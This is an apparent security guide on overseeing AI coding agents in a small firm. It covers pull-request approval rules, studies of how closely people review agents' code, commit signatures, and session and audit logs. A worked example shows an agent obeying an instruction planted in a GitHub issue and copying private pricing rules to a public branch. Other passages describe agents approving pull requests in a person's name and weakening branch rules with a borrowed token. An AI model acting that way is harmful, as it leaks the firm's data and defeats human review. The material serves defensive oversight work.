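According to GitHub, Ben's approval of a pull request that he asked Copilot for doesn't count toward the required number. In its guide to Copilot's risks, GitHub says that it prevents him from approving at all. Either way, another reviewer, in this case Ana, must approve it. GitHub applies the same restriction to the creator of an automation. Copilot itself can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review.

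The restriction covers the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. Suppose Ben asks Copilot to create one, and Ana comments on it, "@copilot, also raise the refund limit." If Copilot makes the change and Ana approves the pull request, she has approved a change she requested herself, and Ben may never have seen it. A rule that the last person to push can't give the final approval might not help, because Copilot pushed the change. The safest course is for Ana to request the new refund limit in a separate pull request and for Ben to approve it.

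The gap may be wider with agents from other companies. GitHub records who asked for Copilot's work, but a request to Claude Tag arrives through Slack. If Claude then opens a pull request under its own account, GitHub has no record of Ben's request and would presumably count his approval. Ana could close this gap by requiring two approvals, but then every change a developer writes by hand would need three people. She could instead keep Claude Tag out of Billing.

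### When the agent opens the pull request as Ben

In a cloud session, Ben can review the changes and tap a button to create the pull request. The session works through his GitHub connection, so GitHub should list him as the author, which means he can't approve the pull request. Ana has to review it, as she would if he had written the code himself. In this respect, an agent that uses Ben's account is safer than one with its own account.

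An agent that uses a person's GitHub account can also approve other people's pull requests in that person's name. Suppose Ana's session opens a pull request as Ana, and Ben asks his own session to review it. If the agent submits an approval through Ben's account, GitHub counts it as a second person's approval, even if neither Ana nor Ben has read the code. The classifier blocks Claude from approving its own pull request, but it isn't clear whether it would treat one from Ana's session as Claude's own when Ben's session reviews it. Ben should limit his agent to comments and submit any approval himself.

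Since September 2026, a firm can also let a model openly approve pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting that lets Copilot's review feature, which is separate from the cloud agent, submit an approval that counts toward the required number. The setting is off by default, and GitHub says Copilot otherwise leaves only comments. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval.

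With that setting on and one approval required, Ben could open a pull request, get Copilot's approval and merge it. If Ana uses the feature, she should require two approvals so that at least one comes from a colleague.

| How Ben makes the change | Who GitHub lists as the author | Does Ben's approval count? | Fewest people needed, with one required approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| He writes it himself | Ben | No | Two |
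| Through a Claude cloud session | Ben | No | Two |
| By asking Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | No | Two |
| By asking Claude Tag in Slack | Claude, if it uses its own account | Presumably | One |
| Through a Claude cloud session, with Copilot's approvals turned on | Ben | No | One |

The table assumes that people submit their own approvals and that nobody can bypass the rule. If Ana can bypass it, she can merge without any approval.

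### How closely people review agents' code

The two-person rule only helps if the second person reads the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers nearly reached the target in the tenth month.

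By the end, AI accounted for about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labeling. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
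| An automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number approved without comment. A reviewer may read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, but this seems less likely at twice the volume.

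The company didn't see a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss defects, and they are weak evidence about security. If an agent copied a key or weakened a login check without breaking anything, developers would have had no obvious reason to reverse the change. The study also covers only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and was unusually enthusiastic about them.

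Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues studied security work in 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents across 2,807 popular GitHub repositories (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, January 2026). They searched for security terms, checked the results by hand and confirmed 1,293 pull requests about security, of which 1,130 had been merged or rejected.

| Closed pull requests | Share merged | Median time until merged or rejected |
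|---|---|---|
| Agents, security | 61.5% | 3.92 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) |
| People, security | 79.2% | 7.00 hours |
| People, other | 83.5% | 4.41 hours |

The agents' security changes also drew more than twice as many review comments as their other changes, which supports Siddiq and colleagues' conclusion that people look harder at agents' security work. But the length of a pull request's description explains most of the difference in merge rates. When the researchers grouped pull requests by this length, security changes with short or medium descriptions were merged as often as other changes. Only those with long descriptions were merged less often, at 53.4% against 60.2% for other changes.

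The seven-minute figure is more worrying for Ana. Somebody who accepts or rejects a change within seven minutes may have read it quickly but adequately, or hardly at all. The figure depends heavily on OpenAI's Codex, which made about two-thirds of the pull requests and had a median of just over a minute for non-security work. One repository supplied 8,913 pull requests, so the typical project may be slower.

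Studies differ widely on how often a second person reviews agents' code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers, where a second person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted its results by contributor, so a few busy contributors may account for much of it. The rate fell below 30% among those the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were common, so agents don't explain all of the difference.

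Reviewers may also be choosing where to spend their time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that public projects that merge some changes without review skipped it for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This makes sense for ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who controls an agent can put harmful code in a test file, and a workflow with access to secrets may run it. If Ana lets some changes through without review, she should choose them by what the code can access.

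AI reviewers don't yet look like a full replacement for human reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compared pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on with those that only people had commented on. Projects merged 45.2% of the first group and 68.4% of the second. Contributors abandoned more of the pull requests in the first group, and the study found that AI comments often gave them little to act on. It didn't test whether AI reviewers miss security flaws, and projects may have left their less promising pull requests to AI, which could explain part of the gap.

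Some evidence favours the agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests by five agents with a matched set by people, 37,623 in total. The agents' code was less likely to contain warning signs such as a password written into the code, and projects reversed Codex's changes about half as often as people's. But this study, Siddiq's and the comparison of AI reviewers all used the same dataset, AIDev, so they don't independently confirm one another. Average code quality is also a poor guide to the rare change that somebody has tricked an agent into making.

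The records that He and Siddiq used don't include the reviewer's device, so we can't tell from them whether people review less carefully on a phone. A small screen shows fewer lines and makes it harder to open the other files that a change affects. Until someone measures the difference, Ben could reasonably approve a plan on the train and wait until he is at his desk to review the changes to Billing.

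## Commit authorship, session logs and audit logs

Some harmful changes will get past reviewers, and an agent may push others before anyone has looked. Ana then has to answer five questions:

1. Who asked for the work?
2. What did the agent read?
3. What did it run?
4. What did it change?
5. Whose credential did it use?

Tracing an agent's work usually requires several records. Commits show what changed. The session log, which covers one agent task, shows the instructions the agent received and the steps it took. An audit log records an organisation's security-relevant events, such as sign-ins and settings changes. GitHub and the agent's provider each keep one.

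### Whose name is on the commit

Each Git commit records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the history. Both are plain text that Git takes from its settings, so anyone who can push can enter any name. GitHub links a commit to an account by the email address in the commit, which can make a false name look genuine.

Providers record commit authorship differently. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of the cloud agent's commits and the person who requested the change as co-author. Each commit message also links to the session log. A developer who finds a strange line months later can see that an agent wrote it and who started the task.

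Mistral lists the user as the author of the commits and the pull request, although the committer can differ. Ben's colleagues would therefore see his name on code he might not have read.

The label on a Claude cloud session's replies to reviewers helps people reading the thread, but GitHub's records list those replies and the session's pushes under Ben's account. When Claude Tag uses its own GitHub account, by contrast, Ana can see that Claude did the work but not who asked for it.

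| Agent | Account that GitHub shows | How a colleague can tell that an agent was involved | Where to find the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | The author's name and the signature | The co-author line |
| Mistral Vibe Code Web | The developer | Not from the author's name | The author's name |
| Claude cloud session | The developer, for pushes and replies | The label, on replies | The account's name |
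| Claude Tag with its own account | Claude | The account's name | The Slack thread or the session log |

Copilot's arrangement is the most useful of these because it identifies both the agent and the requester. Ana could get part of this benefit elsewhere by adding an instruction to each project's `CLAUDE.md` to name the agent and link to the session in every commit message. The model might not follow the instruction, so a missing link wouldn't prove that a person wrote the code.

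None of these arrangements would identify Chloe if a sentence in her issue led to the change.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature is better evidence of a commit's origin than the author's name. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a public key, which anyone can use to check signatures. The signing program uses the private key to produce a signature from the commit's contents, including its message and author. If somebody changes the contents afterwards, the signature no longer matches them.

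A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to a particular key signed the commit, and that the content hasn't changed since. GitHub displays Copilot's signed commits as "Verified", which can expose a forgery. A dishonest developer could enter "Copilot" as the author of a harmful commit to shift the blame to the agent, but couldn't produce Copilot's signature.

The signature doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the code or that the code is safe. If Chloe's text leads Copilot to add a harmful line, Copilot signs that commit too.

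How reliably a signature ties a commit to Ben depends on who can use his key. A malicious script in an Anthropic cloud session can't copy the signing keys, but the agent can presumably still get its commits signed. If Git on Ben's laptop signs automatically with a key that needs no password, an agent running there through Remote Control would produce signed commits that look exactly like his own. A hardware key that he has to touch for each signature would prevent this, although he could still touch it without reading the commit.

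### What session logs contain

Administrators can read Copilot's session logs, which include the results of the security checks the agent ran on its code. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a way to collect session data centrally. Since July, firms that create and control their employees' GitHub accounts have been able to get the prompts, responses and tool calls from every version of Copilot, including the cloud agent and the terminal version. They can stream the data to their own system or request the last 48 hours of it.

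Anthropic offers something similar through its Compliance API, an interface for a firm's security and legal staff. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, Enterprise customers can use it to get transcripts of Claude Tag sessions and of Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines, but not of Claude Code cloud sessions, including scheduled ones.

This omission applies to the sessions Ben starts from his phone. Anthropic says it logs all operations in cloud sessions for compliance and audit, but it doesn't say on its security page whether customers can see that log. Ana would presumably have to ask Ben to share the session with her. Ben can also delete the session, and Anthropic describes deletion as permanent.

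The transcripts that Ana can get have limits of their own:

- **They show the conversation, not the machine.** If Claude runs `test.sh` on Ben's laptop and the script quietly copies a key to another server, the transcript contains the command and whatever it printed, but not the copying.
- **They shorten long results.** By default Anthropic cuts each text entry in a tool's result to 10,000 bytes, so a planted instruction near the end of a long file could be missing. Ana can request up to about 1 MiB.
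- **They can misrepresent who gave an instruction.** The contents of `CLAUDE.md` appear as ordinary user messages. If a contributor planted an instruction in that file, Ana might think Ben had typed it.
- **They leave out the model's reasoning.** Ana can see that Claude read Chloe's issue and then opened a file in Billing, but has to infer that the first led to the second.

Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or keys in these transcripts, so anyone who can read the transcripts may find working credentials. Ana should limit access to the transcripts as carefully as she limits access to the repositories.

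According to Anthropic, Claude Code also keeps a plain-text copy of each local session on the developer's computer, for 30 days by default. An agent that runs without a sandbox can probably edit or delete that file. Anthropic's copy is better evidence because it contains only the requests that reached Anthropic's servers.

### What audit logs contain

GitHub names each event after a category and an operation, such as `repo.create` or `pull_request.create`. The fields in GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* include the account that acted, an identifier for the token, the kind of token and the program that made the request. For Copilot, GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists four fields that matter most to an investigator:

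| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `action` | What the agent did, such as creating a pull request |
| `actor_is_agent` | Whether an AI agent acted |
| `agent_session_id` | The session that produced the event |
| `user` | The person who initiated the event |

Enterprise owners can find these events by filtering the log for `actor:Copilot`.

GitHub's *What are audit logs?* says that the log goes back 180 days but keeps Git events (pushes, pulls and clones) for only seven. These are the records Ana most needs when an agent has written to a repository. GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*, a guide for Enterprise Cloud customers, adds that the log's web page doesn't show them, so Ana would have to fetch them through the API or stream them to the firm's own storage. Streaming would also let her keep them for more than a week.

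Anthropic's equivalent is the Activity Feed, part of the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists more than 600 kinds of event, including:

- `ccr_session_created`, `ccr_session_updated` and `ccr_session_deleted`, for Claude Code sessions. The prefix "ccr" also appears in a setting for cloud sessions, so these events presumably cover them.
- `ccr_session_file_added`, when a user adds a file to a session, though Anthropic doesn't record every such file.
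- An event for each attempt to import a personal GitHub token for Claude Code, with the outcome.
- Events for linking the Claude GitHub App to the firm's Claude organisation and unlinking it.

Without the token event, Ana may not know who in the firm has used `/web-setup` until somebody leaves or a token leaks.

When a signed-in user acts, the Activity Feed records the user's ID, email address, IP address and browser or app. But Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* warns that actions by processes Anthropic runs on a user's behalf can appear as the user's own. An entry with Ben's name is therefore strong evidence that his account was involved, but weaker evidence that he acted himself.

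Anthropic also lets Enterprise Owners download an audit log as a spreadsheet. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* mostly describes events for sign-ins, invitations, chats and projects, and none for coding sessions. The log has a column for whether somebody used an iPhone or an Android phone, which could help after a theft.

| Record | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub audit log, most events | 180 days | Administrators |
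| GitHub audit log, Git events | 7 days | Administrators, through the API or a stream |
| Copilot session data, on request | 48 hours | Enterprise owners |
| Claude Activity Feed | 6 years | Holders of a suitable access key |
| Claude audit log download | The past 180 days | Owners |
| Claude Code transcript from a developer's machine | 6 years by default at Anthropic, 30 days on the machine | Holders of a suitable access key, and whoever can open the developer's files |
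| Claude Tag transcript | Until someone deletes it, for example by removing its channel | Holders of a suitable access key |
| Claude cloud session log | Ben can delete it at any time | Ben, and anyone he shares it with |

Six years is ample, but the feed starts only when a firm turns on the Compliance API, and Anthropic doesn't add earlier events. The same applies to transcripts from developers' machines. Ana therefore needs to turn on the API before an incident happens.

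### Matching the two sides

To connect a session with its effects, Ana needs an identifier that appears in both the provider's records and GitHub's. With Copilot, GitHub keeps both sets of records, and `agent_session_id` links an audit event to its session. She can also follow the link in the commit message.

With a Claude cloud session, Ana has to match the account, the repository and the time. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* suggests using the permanent user ID instead of an email address, because addresses change. GitHub uses different account names, so she also needs a list matching Claude users to GitHub accounts. If Ben runs two sessions on one repository at the same time, she may not be able to tell them apart this way.

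### One leak, reconstructed

Suppose the firm has Enterprise plans with both GitHub and Anthropic, and turned on the Compliance API before it let anyone use cloud sessions. Ben connected GitHub through the browser. On the train on Monday morning, he starts a cloud session with both Shop and Billing attached, puts it in Accept edits mode and asks it to fix the fault described in Chloe's issue. The issue also includes an instruction for any agent to add the firm's pricing rules to its branch "for comparison". The agent copies a file from Billing and pushes it to a branch on Shop, where anyone can read it.

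A colleague notices on Wednesday. Ana works backwards from the branch:

1. The commit shows which lines came from Billing.
2. GitHub's Git events show a push to Shop from Ben's account at 08:31, and clones of Shop and Billing at 08:12. The token details point to an app, not to the login on his laptop.
3. Anthropic's feed has a `ccr_session_created` event for Ben at 08:11, from a mobile network's address.
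4. Ben shares the session. Its log contains his request, the text of Chloe's issue, the command that copied the file and the push.
5. Ana opens the issue on GitHub and finds the same sentence.

She can now answer all five questions. She deletes the branch and the sentence, and treats the pricing rules as public, because somebody may have copied them in the two days before she found out.

Now suppose that Ben panicked on Tuesday evening and deleted the session. Ana would still have a `ccr_session_deleted` event with the time and his account, but much less else:

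| Question | With the session log | After Ben deletes the session |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Ben, in his own words, with Chloe's sentence added | Ben's account started a session |
| What did the agent read? | Chloe's issue and a file in Billing | It cloned both repositories |
| What did it run? | Each command | Unknown |
| What did it change? | The branch on Shop | The branch on Shop |
| Whose credential did it use? | Ben's | Ben's |

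Without the log, Ana can't easily tell whether Ben copied the file deliberately, the agent made a mistake or Chloe planted an instruction. If she read Chloe's issue, she might suspect it, but she couldn't show that the agent had read it. A thief using Ben's account could also delete a session to hide the cause, though the internet address in the feed might expose the thief.

If nobody had noticed for another week and Ana hadn't been streaming GitHub's log, the records of the push and the clones would also have been lost. On a cheaper plan, she might have had very few records to begin with. Anthropic offers the feed through its *Compliance API* to customers of Claude Enterprise and Console, its service for software developers, so a firm on the Team plan would depend on Ben's own session list.

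### When the agent looks like Ana

A harder case would be a session that uses the token Ana sent with `/web-setup`. If the agent sent GitHub's API a request to weaken the branch rule on Billing, and neither the proxy nor GitHub blocked the request, GitHub's audit log would list Ana as the person who changed the rule.

The token's identifier wouldn't distinguish her actions from the agent's, because her own command-line tool uses the same token. The program name might not either, since a cloud session can also run `gh`. Anthropic's feed would show that she had a session open at the time, but if she was also working at her desk, only the session log could show which actions were the agent's.

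This is another reason for her to give agents a second GitHub account, since anything done under it would be the agent's work or a misuse of its login. A browser connection would also help, because GitHub would issue a separate token for it.

A session on Ben's personal Claude plan wouldn't appear in the firm's feed at all. GitHub would show only a push from Ben's account, made with a token that Ana might not recognise.

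### Using the records in time

Logs let Ana notice misuse, cut it off and establish who was responsible. For detection, she could set an alert for any of these:

- a session that starts from an unfamiliar address
- an imported personal token
- a change to a branch rule or its bypass list
- a session that somebody deletes soon after a push

Somebody has to read the alerts. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, says that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". It advises firms to send the data to whatever security review they already run. A firm as small as Ana's may not have one, so a weekly look at a few event types would be more realistic than a system nobody maintains.

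The logs also help Ana revoke the right credential. GitHub records a hash of each token, a fingerprint computed from it, so if she finds a leaked token, she can compute its hash and search for everything done with it. For accountability, Anthropic suggests storing exported records with their source, the query, the time of the export and a hash of the content. Anthropic's feed also records each use of the Compliance API, which shows who has been reading colleagues' sessions.

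The logs can't stop a push. Anthropic makes events available within about a minute, but Billing starts deploying as soon as main changes, so even a quick alert would usually reach Ana after the deployment had begun. Anthropic's inference hooks let a firm's own server refuse a prompt before Claude answers it, but they check what goes to the model, not what the agent pushes.
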